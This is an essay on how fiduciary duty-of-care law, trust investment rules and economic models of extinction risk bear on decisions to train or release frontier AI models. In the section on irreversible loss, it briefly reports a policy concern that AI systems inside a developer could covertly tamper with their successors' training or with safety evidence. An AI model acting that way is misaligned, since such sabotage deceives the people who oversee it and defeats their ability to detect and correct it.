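# The duty of care in decisions to train or deploy frontier AI when failure would be catastrophic and irreversible

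## What a duty of care is and who owes one for frontier AI

A duty of care is a legal duty to act with the attention, information and skill that a prudent person would use in the same position. Drivers owe one to other people on the road, and doctors owe one to their patients. Fiduciaries, such as company directors and trustees who invest a family's savings, also owe one. They hold power over another person's interests and have a legal duty to use it for that person. Over many decades, judges have worked out what care fiduciaries must take, mostly in disputes about money.

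Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A small number of people decide whether a company trains the next one and whether it goes on sale. "Steward" here means anyone who makes those decisions, whether or not the law makes them a fiduciary for the people the model could hurt. Some of these companies accept in their own policies that a failure could be catastrophic. A steward is therefore taking a serious risk on behalf of other people. Courts have long judged decisions of this sort, but nearly always in cases where money could make up for the loss.

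Fiduciaries owe loyalty as well as care. *The Duty of Care in American Corporate Law* (Eisenberg, 2004) distinguishes the two by self-interest. The duty of loyalty applies when directors and officers have a personal stake in a decision, and the duty of care applies when they don't. A director who votes to release a model without looking at the safety tests has a duty-of-care problem. If she has studied the tests but votes yes because the launch will raise the price of another business she owns, the problem is loyalty. *The Delaware Way*, an official guide to the law of Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, also puts good faith and obedience to the law under loyalty, so a director cannot have the company break the law for profit, however carefully she planned it.

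The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, asks directors and officers to take the care that "an ordinarily prudent person" would take in a like position and similar circumstances. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state legislatures, used the same phrase in its rule for directors until its drafters removed it. Eisenberg reports that they thought the phrase suggested caution, when taking risks is central to a director's job. Prudence is a trust law term, and some company lawyers have moved away from it. Their reason makes good sense for a firm that might lose its investors' money, but rather less for one whose mistake might kill people who never invested in it.

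### What directors should do and what courts will punish

A standard of conduct is what the law requires of a fiduciary. A standard of review is the test a court applies when deciding whether to hold the fiduciary liable. In most areas of life the two are the same. In Eisenberg's example, drivers must drive carefully, and if one is sued over a crash, the court asks whether that driver drove carefully.

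Courts tell company directors to act carefully but judge their liability by a more lenient standard. The judge in *In re Trados*, a 2013 ruling of the Delaware courts, wrote that in every situation the standard of review is "more forgiving of directors" than the standard of conduct. Directors are in roughly the position drivers would be in if courts told them to drive carefully but held them liable only for extreme recklessness, in which case far fewer drivers would pay damages.

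Much of that forgiveness comes from the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and without a conflict of interest. While the presumption holds, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly. Eisenberg lists four conditions for the rule's protection: the director must have actually made a judgment, so mere inaction does not count; informed herself as far as she reasonably thought appropriate; acted in good faith; and had no financial interest in the matter. Courts therefore look harder at how directors reached a decision than at whether it was a good one. A director who prepares properly and then decides badly is usually not liable, whereas a driver who makes a bad decision is liable however well he thought it over.

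Delaware courts find a breach of the duty of care only where there was gross negligence, which the State of Delaware describes as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute also lets a company's certificate of incorporation include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care but not for breaches of loyalty. At a company with such a clause, a director who was honest but grossly careless pays no damages. Judges and legislators accept this largely because they want directors to take risks with investors' money.

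Eisenberg (1993), in *The Divergence of Standards of Conduct and Standards of Review*, set out the distinction between the two standards, but not everyone accepts it. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Three Fiduciaries of Delaware Corporate Law* (2020) calls the theory an error and doubts that the standards really differ. Velasco, in *The role of aspiration in corporate fiduciary duties*, accepts that they differ but worries that people who care mainly about the bottom line may conclude that the demanding standard of conduct means nothing. That worry has some force, but a conscientious steward deciding whether to approve a release wants to know what she ought to do, and the lenient standard of review only establishes how badly she would have to behave to lose a lawsuit.

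### Who decides, and for whom

In an ordinary large company, the officers manage the business and the board chooses and oversees them. Decisions about frontier models mostly follow that pattern.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework now in version 3.4, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety rules. They decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether any plans for development or deployment go ahead, then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the directors. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers' models already pose.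 Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen anything in the company's prospectus that explicitly requires leaving such decisions to the board.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is both an officer and a director of a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a "purpose trust", whose trustees must use their powers to see that the company strikes that balance responsibly. The trustees owe their duty to that purpose, and no member of the public is their beneficiary in the way a child is the beneficiary of a family trust.

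OpenAI splits the decision to release a model between two legal entities. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated stand-in has final say over release. Altman acts as an officer of the commercial company, which became a Delaware public benefit corporation in October 2025. But the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. A memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and California's attorney general gives the committee that authority. The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints and removes the commercial company's directors, so its members act for a charity. Many of the Foundation's directors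 also sit on the commercial board, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval.

Google has the simplest legal position of the three. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) classes its parent, Alphabet, as a traditional for-profit corporation. Whoever approves a Gemini model acts on Alphabet's behalf, and Alphabet's directors and officers owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Google DeepMind's stated mission of building AI "responsibly to benefit humanity" does not extend those duties to anyone else.

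Those duties protect the public only indirectly. In *Trados*, a case about the $60 million sale of a software company that left the common stockholders with nothing, the Delaware court restated that directors must manage the corporation for the ultimate benefit of its stockholders and may consider other groups only as a means to that end. The ruling was about sale proceeds, so applying it to the release of an AI model is an argument by analogy. The analogy is close for Alphabet and somewhat weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI because of the balancing requirement. Even so, by Anthropic's own account, benefit-corporation status permits directors to weigh the public's interests without making them directly accountable to the public.

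Anthropic notes that companies often pay directors in stock, which ties their incentives to the stockholders' interests. Company lawyers generally see this as an advantage. If directors owed their loyalty to the public instead, the same shares would look like a conflict of interest, which is presumably why Anthropic wanted trustees with no financial stake.

The person who signs off on a model usually acts as an officer, but most of the famous cases concern directors, so their lessons apply only indirectly to a chief executive. Officers also owe a duty of care, though the CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that there has been little debate about what their duties should aim at.

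### OpenAI's fiduciary duty to humanity

OpenAI appears to have gone further by writing in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Read literally, that would make every person alive a beneficiary.

The title of OpenAI's Charter is slightly misleading. The document is a published statement of the principles OpenAI follows in pursuing its mission, whereas a charter in corporate law is the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state and that binds its directors. A company can issue statements of principles as it likes, and Altman (2026) published a newer one, *Our principles*, in April.

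Even if a judge took the sentence at face value, somebody would still have to bring the case. Latsonas (2026) explains in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that the intended beneficiaries of a nonprofit cannot go to court to enforce its purpose, a task that falls mainly to state attorneys general. Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue its directors on the company's behalf for neglecting the public benefit, but they sue as stockholders rather than as beneficiaries. Latsonas also doubts that a duty so broad could constrain anyone. Humanity has an interest both in getting new medicines early and in avoiding accidents, and a steward could cite one or the other to defend almost any release date.

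The best argument on the other side rests on OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which are legally binding, rather than on its Charter. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposes OpenAI's restructuring, contends that the nonprofit owes the public a special fiduciary duty because its articles commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. But the letter is addressed to the attorneys general, who have the power to enforce that duty and have used it. According to Latsonas, OpenAI reached agreement with California and Delaware after their attorneys general raised the possibility of blocking its conversion. A citizen who thinks the safety committee should have stopped a particular model can complain to an attorney general, but has no claim of her own under the Charter.

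### Company ruin and irreparable public loss

OpenAI and Anthropic use "catastrophic" differently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the definition in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Anthropic uses the word in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

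These meanings of "catastrophic" are very far apart. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could pay for $1 billion of property damage with less than one percent of its money and keep operating. Harm on the scale Anthropic describes is the harder problem for the law of care, so "catastrophic" here means harm to whole societies or to humanity.

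A loss is irreversible when nobody can later restore what has gone, at any price. A banking collapse may be catastrophic but still reversible, while a single death is irreversible but not catastrophic in this sense. The irreversible step can also come well before any visible harm. One danger described in Anthropic's policy is that AI systems inside an AI company might tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence about their safety, in a way that leaves the odds of a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially higher". The policy adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed.

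In most of the decided cases, the worst outcome is that the company fails and its stockholders lose their investment. They chose to invest and could have diversified. Courts can still divide what is left, and competitors take over the customers. An irreparable public loss, by contrast, is one that no survivor could repair or compensate. Human extinction is the clearest example, and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems would be another.

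Size alone does not separate irreparable harm from harm that is only very expensive. Anthropic's policy covers novel weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A disaster like that would bankrupt any developer made to pay for it, and nothing could compensate the dead. Yet most people would survive, and governments could rebuild much of what was lost. Such a disaster falls between the two categories, closer to irreparable for bereaved families and closer to very expensive for everyone else.

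The lenient side of company law suits decisions that risk ruining the company, because stockholders who agree to an exculpation clause give up their own claims and share in the profits when a gamble pays off. Members of the public have made no such bargain. Anthropic makes a version of this point, that people who do not contract with a company cannot charge it for the costs it imposes on them. Court review also happens after the decision, and it needs a claimant, a solvent defendant and a working court. After an irreparable public loss, there might be none of these. Any protection from the law of care would therefore have to come from the standard of conduct, before the decision is made.

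Some features of ordinary prudence in the decided cases seem likely to apply with little change even when nobody could repair the loss. For example, reading the evidence before deciding takes about the same effort whatever the stakes, and it matters more when they are high. Tolerance for a risk taken in good faith that turns out badly is much harder to carry over, because it assumes that gains from later decisions can make up for the loss.

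## The Uniform Prudent Investor Act and risks that cannot be diversified

Trust law has the most detailed rules on when gains can offset losses elsewhere. A typical trust supports a widow from its income and passes what remains to her children when she dies. Lawyers have argued for two centuries about how much risk a prudent trustee may take. Every American state now has the Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 or a similar law. Under these laws, courts judge each investment by its role in the whole portfolio.

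The Act covers only people who invest trust property, so it applies to releasing an AI model only by analogy. The analogy is useful partly because it fails where the Act relies on spreading risk, since nobody can spread the risk of a catastrophe that destroys the whole portfolio.

### From government bonds to the whole portfolio

The American rule on how trustees may invest began with a $50,000 fund that a man left in trust for his wife. After her death, the capital was to go to Harvard College and Massachusetts General Hospital. The trustees bought manufacturing and insurance shares, the shares fell, and the college and the hospital asked the court to make the surviving trustee pay for the loss. English courts at the time expected trustees to buy securities that the government had promised to repay.

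In *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory* (1830), Justice Putnam argued that government promises were not especially safe, since public debt had fluctuated as much as bank shares, and that even a title to land could fail. "Do what you will, the capital is at hazard," he wrote. He required trustees to act as prudent and intelligent people do when they invest their own money for the long term, weighing the probable income against the probable safety of the capital. A trustee who did so would not have to make good a loss. The college and the hospital would have lost the case even without this rule, because the will allowed such shares and neither institution had appealed when a lower court approved the selection.

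Putnam did set limits on what trustees could do with the fund. They could not gamble it on lotteries, even if the man who left the money had been lucky with them. Nor could they buy into a company that paid large dividends but would cease to exist at about the time the widow was likely to die, since the college and the hospital would then get nothing. This second limit is closer to the AI problem than anything else in the opinion, because it bars a trustee from enriching the present beneficiaries, however large the dividends, with an investment that leaves nothing for the later ones.

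Later courts made Putnam's flexible standard much more rigid. *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017) describes how judges generalized from individual cases until whole classes of investment counted as "speculative" and therefore imprudent. In 1959 the American Law Institute's summary of trust law still treated shares in a company without regular earnings and dividends as presumptively improper. Courts also examined each holding separately, so a trustee could be liable for one risky share that failed even if it had made sense as part of the whole fund. This gave trustees a reason not to diversify.

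Financial economists had meanwhile shown that a portfolio can be much less risky than the investments in it. The American Law Institute adopted a new rule on that basis in 1990, now part of its Restatement (Third) of Trusts, and the 1994 Act followed. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995), a bill to adopt the Act in that state, reprints the drafters' official comments. Under the Act, trustees must choose an overall strategy whose risks and returns suit the trust, and courts must evaluate each holding "not in isolation but in the context of the trust portfolio as a whole". No type of investment is imprudent in itself. Trustees must also diversify unless special circumstances, such as a family's wish to keep its business, make it better not to. Courts judge trustees by what they knew at the time and expect expert trustees to use their expertise.

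The Act's comments explain the duty to diversify by distinguishing compensated from uncompensated risk. Investors who buy shares in a start-up expect a higher return than they would get from an established company, which compensates them for the extra risk. The market offers no such compensation for the risk of owning shares in too few companies. During the 1973 oil embargo, for example, international oil companies lost value while American oil producers and coal companies gained. Someone who owned only the international companies had no gains to offset the loss, and no higher expected return to compensate for the extra risk.

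How much compensated risk a trustee should take depends on the beneficiaries. The drafters contrast an elderly widow of modest means, who cannot afford a bad year, with a rich young heir who can wait for prices to recover.

### How trustees responded

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff studied whether trustees matched risk to beneficiaries once the law let them hold more shares. They used annual reports that banks file with the federal deposit insurer, covering more than 52,000 bank-years from 1986 to 2008. States adopted the new rule at different times, so the researchers could compare banks in states that had changed their law with banks in states that had not yet. They had no direct measure of how much risk each trust could bear, so they used each bank's average account size, reasoning that a larger trust can keep paying its beneficiaries through a bad year and that people with large trusts tend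 to have other money.

After a state adopted the rule, the proportion of trust money in shares rose by 3.34 percentage points on average. At banks with mid-sized accounts (25th to 90th percentile), the increase was about 4 points in most versions of the analysis. It grew to roughly 6 points after five years, and there was no sign of it before the law changed. Banks with the smallest accounts did not move into shares, and the results for the largest accounts were inconsistent.

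The study also found indirect evidence that trustees kept adjusting their portfolios. Since trusts now held more shares, their year-end values should have followed the stock market's annual returns more closely. They did not, though they did follow returns from January to September more closely. Both findings make sense if trustees restored their planned mix by selling some shares after prices rose. However, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff had only year-end figures, and they acknowledge that trustees may also have diversified more broadly.

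After the financial crisis of 2008, critics said that the rule had encouraged trustees to put too much money into shares, and some wanted to bring back lists of approved investments. The study is decent evidence against them. Trustees working under a flexible standard seem to have treated small, fragile funds differently from robust ones, as the drafters had hoped. The study does not establish that trustees chose the right amount of risk, which Schanzenbach and Sitkoff decline to judge.

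An AI steward would find the standard harder to apply than a bank trustee does. The trustee can look up a century of stock prices, and a regulator checks the accounts. Even a badly timed investment in 2007 usually left the trust with some assets from which to recover.

### The arithmetic of spreading risk

A little algebra makes clear what diversification can do. Suppose a fund holds n investments of equal size. Each has volatility s, meaning the typical size of its swings around its average return, and any two have correlation r, which is 0 if they move independently and 1 if they move in lockstep. The variance of the whole fund, which is its volatility squared, is

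s²/n + (1 − 1/n)rs².

If a fund holds 50 investments that each have a volatility of 30% and move independently (r = 0), the fund's volatility is only 4.2%. Good years for some holdings cancel bad years for others. With a modest correlation of 0.2, the fund's volatility is 13.9%, more than three times as high.

Buying more investments hardly helps after that. As n grows, s²/n shrinks toward zero, but the rest of the expression approaches rs², so in this example the volatility never falls below 13.4%. The remaining risk is undiversifiable because it comes from recessions, wars and other events that hit most companies together. Investors who own a share of the whole market worry about it more than about the fate of any single company.

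The Act lets trustees accept risk that cannot be diversified because the market offers higher expected returns for bearing it and because a suitable beneficiary can withstand years of losses. Both reasons assume that the beneficiary will still be there after a loss to receive later returns.

### When one failure ends everything

Now suppose that each of 50 ventures has an independent 1% chance of ending everything, including the other 49 ventures and the people who own them. The chance of surviving all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Each venture added to the portfolio increases the total risk of ruin, from 1% with one venture to nearly 10% with ten and about 40% with fifty.

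In a fund of 50 ordinary ventures, by contrast, each venture has a 1% chance of failing and can lose only its own fiftieth of the money. On average this fund loses 1% of its value to failures, and if the failures are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is practically nil. Each venture's odds are the same as before, but the outcomes combine differently. Ordinary gains and losses add up, so a good result can offset a bad one. When any single failure can destroy the whole fund, the outcomes multiply, so one zero makes the total zero however well the other ventures do.

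In the oil example, the gains on coal shares helped only because the coal companies, the stock exchange and the investor still existed. A catastrophe that kills the beneficiaries leaves nobody to receive the gains. It also removes the purpose of the trust, which trustees must use under the Act to judge how much risk is suitable.

When any one venture could end everything, independent risks are worse than shared ones, because each new venture adds another chance of disaster. Ordinary investors, by contrast, want holdings that fail independently. If all 50 ventures shared a single hidden flaw with a 1% chance of being fatal, the total risk would stay at 1%. The risks from frontier models are probably partly shared. Successive models from one company use similar methods, so a safe year with one is some evidence that the next will be safe. But greater capabilities can bring new ways to fail,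 which makes the earlier safe year less reassuring.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the chance that a given model will cause an irreversible catastrophe. But because risk accumulates across releases, a steward has good reason to judge them together, as the Act requires trustees to judge a whole portfolio. Courts under the old law judged investments one at a time and were often too strict, but a steward who judges releases that way is likely to be too lenient, because a small risk is easy to approve repeatedly. To keep the total risk from 50 independent releases below 1%, she would have to limit the risk from each to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000.

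Banks that serve as trustees usually write an investment policy statement for each trust, setting out how much risk the account can tolerate and the intended mix of assets. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff quote the federal bank regulator's warning that failing to write one "invites a presumption of imprudent conduct." An AI company could set a written limit on the combined risk of everything it plans to train and release, and count the risk of each approval against that limit. No court has required this of an AI developer, and the estimates would be rough. But without a limit, it is hard to see how anyone would notice that many individually reasonable decisions had created an unreasonable total risk.

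### How much risk the benefits could justify

The acceptable risk may still be greater than zero. People often accept small risks of death to get to work faster or to have an operation that might help them. If AI makes people much richer or healthier, some chance of catastrophe might be worth taking, and economists have tried to estimate how large a chance.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) begins with a deliberately simple model in which AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, then stop and keep the gains. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to study the trade-off, not to make predictions.

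When to stop depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 by the usual estimates and average consumption is about $40,000, so the ratio is about 6. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worth having as long as the ratio is below 10. As people get richer, though, they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them, so the ratio rises, and they should stop once it reaches 10.

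How quickly that happens depends on how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10. This takes 40 years, by which time the cumulative chance of extinction is about one in three.

Jones also tries utility functions in which extra money loses its value faster. He measures risk aversion with a number, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who are more risk-averse. With γ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% total risk of extinction. With γ at 3, the acceptable total risk is about 2%. If the danger is 2% a year instead of 1%, the gain no longer justifies the risk even at the start, and everyone should refuse,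 including people with logarithmic utility.

A second version of the model is closer to a release decision because the extinction risk comes all at once, when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and one that makes consumption infinite overnight.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% annual growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
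|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With γ at 2, even unlimited wealth would not justify an extinction risk above 7.1% in Jones's model, because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If death scores 0, an average American life today scores 6 on Jones's figures, and infinite wealth could raise it only to 7. Someone risking a life that scores 6 for one that scores 7 should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death, or about 14%. Ordinary economic growth would eventually deliver much of the same improvement without the gamble, which halves the limit to 7.1%. With logarithmic utility, well-being has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune can outweigh almost any risk.

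Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different set of scenarios. Society should tolerate very little existential risk when risk aversion (γ) is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth, and far more when γ is 1 or below. The agreement gives some reason to trust the mathematics, but both results depend on the same kind of utility function, and a steward cannot learn the correct value of γ from either.

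Jones thinks risk-aversion values above 1 are more realistic, as do most economists who work on this. With logarithmic utility, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. In lecture slides, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". If so, a founder could sincerely think a 20% chance of disaster worth taking. Under the Act, her own tolerance for risk would not matter, because a trustee must choose a level of risk that suits the trust and its beneficiaries.

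People differ in how much risk they will tolerate, which makes it hard to choose for all of them. Jones points out that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, since extra money would do more for them. In the Act's example, by contrast, the poor widow needs the safer portfolio. The examples differ because the widow could lose money she needs to live on, while the poor people Jones describes would be risking their lives to escape poverty. The Act requires trustees to treat beneficiaries with differing interests impartially, but it has no formula for doing so. This problem is most extreme for a steward who acts for everyone on Earth.

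### Paying to reduce the risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, society either takes the gamble or refuses it. A steward can usually also spend money to make the gamble safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks what that spending is worth.

US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5% to 10% of national income every year could be justified, provided the money reduces the risk.

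That last condition is uncertain. In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it.

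These calculations count only the lives of people alive today, not future generations, so a steward doesn't need an unusual moral philosophy to reach large figures.

The two papers' results are more compatible than their numbers make them appear. People who are already comfortable gain less and less from extra consumption, so they would need a great deal of it to make up for a small chance of death. For the same reason, they would pay a great deal to reduce that chance slightly. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones notes that it may be best to wait until safety work has lowered the risk as far as possible before deciding whether the remaining risk is worth taking. His cutoffs are therefore a poor guide for a company that could still make its model safer. For example, if another year of work could cut a risk from 4% to 1%, a cutoff of 4.9% would not justify skipping that work.

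### Setting AI risk against other catastrophic risks

AI might also prevent catastrophes, for example by helping scientists stop a pandemic. If so, a steward might treat a model as a hedge, like the coal shares during the oil embargo, and weigh the risk it adds against the risks it removes.

Weighing extinction risk against lower mortality makes a much better argument than weighing it against money. Jones observes that existential risk and ordinary mortality are "in the same units" because both are chances of dying. In the table, with γ at 2, halving the death rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%, whereas infinite wealth raises it only to 7.1%. In his slides, Jones illustrates this by comparing a death from cancer with a death from AI, where only the total risk matters.

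That seems right for one person deciding about her own life, but it is less convincing for a whole population. People who die of cancer leave behind others who have children and carry on their work, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Jones's model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. He acknowledges that many people see these as different, and that treating them differently could lead to lower cutoffs.

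The assumption has odd consequences when later generations are given more weight. In the model, this makes people more careful about extinction, as it should, if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can climb above 90%, because every later generation would also live longer. Few people who care about future generations would accept those odds on their behalf. For a trustee, Putnam's expiring company is a better guide. The trustee could not give the widow a larger income if that left the hospital with nothing, and longer lives for people now alive are a similar benefit if they come with a large chance that nobody follows them.

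Comparing the extinction risk from AI with the other extinction risks it could reduce avoids this difficulty, because the harm is the same on both sides, but the possible benefit is smaller. Suppose that all other causes together have a 2% chance of ending humanity over some period, and that AI would cut this to 1%. AI could then add a risk of about 1% before the total risk rose. Even if AI eliminated the other risks, it could add no more than 2%. Jones, who cites the philosopher Toby Ord on the size of these other risks, expects that including them would barely change his spending results if they are small. In that case, reducing them also could not justify a large risk from AI.

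A related argument is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend what safety requires. According to Jones, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have suggested that faster growth might then be safer overall, because it would shorten the dangerous period. Whether that applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, extinction risk builds up as consumption grows, and quadrupling the growth rate halves the expected time until extinction.

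A steward who wants to rely on any of these offsets should show that this particular model would bring the reduction, and that a safer or later model could not bring most of it. She should also count the dangers the model adds, since a model that helps design vaccines might also help someone design a virus.

### The charge of excessive caution

Trustees can be liable for taking too much risk and, since the reform of trust law, for taking too little. The Restatement warns that "undue conservatism" can harm beneficiaries. *The Prudent Investor*, an article on the new rules, gives the example of a $100,000 fund that a trustee keeps in "safe" government bonds for 25 years. With inflation at 5% a year, the heirs receive the equivalent of $29,500. People who want to build AI quickly could fairly say that a steward who keeps a useful model off the market is making the same mistake.

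They have a point, and on Jones's figures it could be a strong one. If AI could cut the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each year of delay would mean about 40 million more deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Those deaths would be irreversible too. A steward who assumes that delay harms no one is making the same mistake as the trustee who thought bonds carried no risk.

Overly cautious decisions can still be corrected. The heirs in the bond example have $29,500 left, which a new trustee could invest better, and a delayed model can be released the next year. The Act also does not generally favor boldness. It requires a level of risk that suits the beneficiaries, and its drafters say that some trusts call for very little. In Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's study, the banks with the smallest accounts kept their shareholdings roughly unchanged after the reform, and that would not be considered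 undue conservatism.

The same figures also provide a rough test of when delay is justified. If a year's delay means that an extra 0.5% of the population dies, it must reduce the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point to save more lives than are lost. This leaves out lost income, which would raise the threshold, and any value placed on future generations, which would lower it. A year of work that reduced the risk from 3% to 1% would easily meet the test, but a year in which the developer learned nothing new would not. A steward who decides to wait should therefore have a plan for using the time.

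## McRitchie v. Zuckerberg and the interests of investors who own the whole market

An investor who owns a small part of nearly every company cannot diversify away a shock to the whole market, so she has a financial reason to care how each company affects the others. If an AI developer makes large profits from a model that then wrecks the economy, she gains on one holding and loses on the rest.

In 2022 a Meta stockholder asked a Delaware court to turn that financial reason into a legal duty. If he had won, directors of AI developers incorporated in Delaware might have had to consider the harm their models could do to the rest of the market. He lost in 2024, but the ruling concerned only company directors. Pension trustees, who hold shares in thousands of companies on behalf of their members, are in a different position.

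### The claim against Meta

The stockholder was James McRitchie, a governance writer known for his shareholder proposals. According to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024), The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to look after the market as a whole, supported him.

Delaware judges usually say that directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. McRitchie pointed out that stockholders are investors and that sensible investors diversify. A diversified investor's returns follow the whole market, and in the long run the market follows the economy. He argued that directors who want to serve their stockholders must therefore run the company in whatever way is best for the economy. As a fallback, he proposed trying the rule only on companies with an outsized effect on the economy, and frontier AI developers would be obvious candidates.

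McRitchie's complaint relied on press reports about leaked Meta documents. In one document, Meta's researchers noted that greater use of Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta's board cited $5 billion of spending on safety, but in 2021 alone the company spent $44 billion buying back its shares.

McRitchie also argued that the directors' Meta stock gave them a conflict of interest, because they profited when Meta did well at the expense of other companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, owned about $67.6 billion of the stock, and outside directors had to own at least $750,000 worth. On this theory, the directors would lose the protection of the business judgment rule and have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair, which is a much stricter test.

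### Why the court dismissed the case

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2024) dismissed the claim before trial. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's facts are true, so Laster did not decide whether Meta had harmed anyone. He held that the directors' standard of conduct is to maximize the company's long-term value for the benefit of its stockholders as holders of that company's stock, regardless of what else they own.

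No Delaware court had stated this rule so plainly, because it had seemed too obvious to mention. "Fish don't talk about water," Laster wrote. He therefore had to infer the rule from older decisions. The most useful was *Revlon*, a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court ruling. Revlon had given its stockholders notes, a form of company debt, in exchange for some of their shares. When the directors later agreed to sell the company, they favored a bidder who promised to support the price of those notes, and the court held that this breached their duty of loyalty. Many of the noteholders were probably still stockholders. If directors could not favor their stockholders' other investments in the same company, McRitchie had little reason to expect them to favor investments in other companies.

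Laster also explained that nineteenth-century judges began to treat directors as fiduciaries because stockholders had entrusted them with capital. Someone who buys shares in Meta hands over only the price of those shares, so the directors' duty covers only that money. This is a sensible account of what stockholders agreed to but a poor guide to who might get hurt. It gives the public an even weaker claim than McRitchie's, since most people have entrusted an AI developer with nothing.

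Laster thought McRitchie's best argument concerned externalities, the costs, such as pollution, that a company imposes on others without paying for them. He called the problem serious but doubted that McRitchie's rule would solve it. He drew on work by the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with shares in every competitor might want them all to produce less and charge more, which would benefit the portfolio at customers' expense. Delaware also has little power to impose such a rule, because a company that disliked it could incorporate in another state.

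Laster thought that legislators should deal with externalities through regulation, which directors must obey even when breaking it would be profitable. This obligation constrains AI developers, but it requires no more than the legislation does and does not cover dangers that no statute addresses.

Laster wrote that if McRitchie had been right, Meta's exculpation clause would not have protected the directors from personal liability for damages, because pursuing the wrong goal or favoring their own holdings could amount to bad faith or disloyalty.

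### What directors may still do

McRitchie had argued that the existing rule barred directors from considering harm to the wider economy at all. Laster disagreed, reasoning that a company that keeps damaging the economy may become a pariah, which would not create lasting value for stockholders. An AI developer's directors can therefore delay a model because an accident would bring lawsuits, bans and lost customers. As in *Trados*, though, directors can consider harm to the public only as far as it hurts the company.

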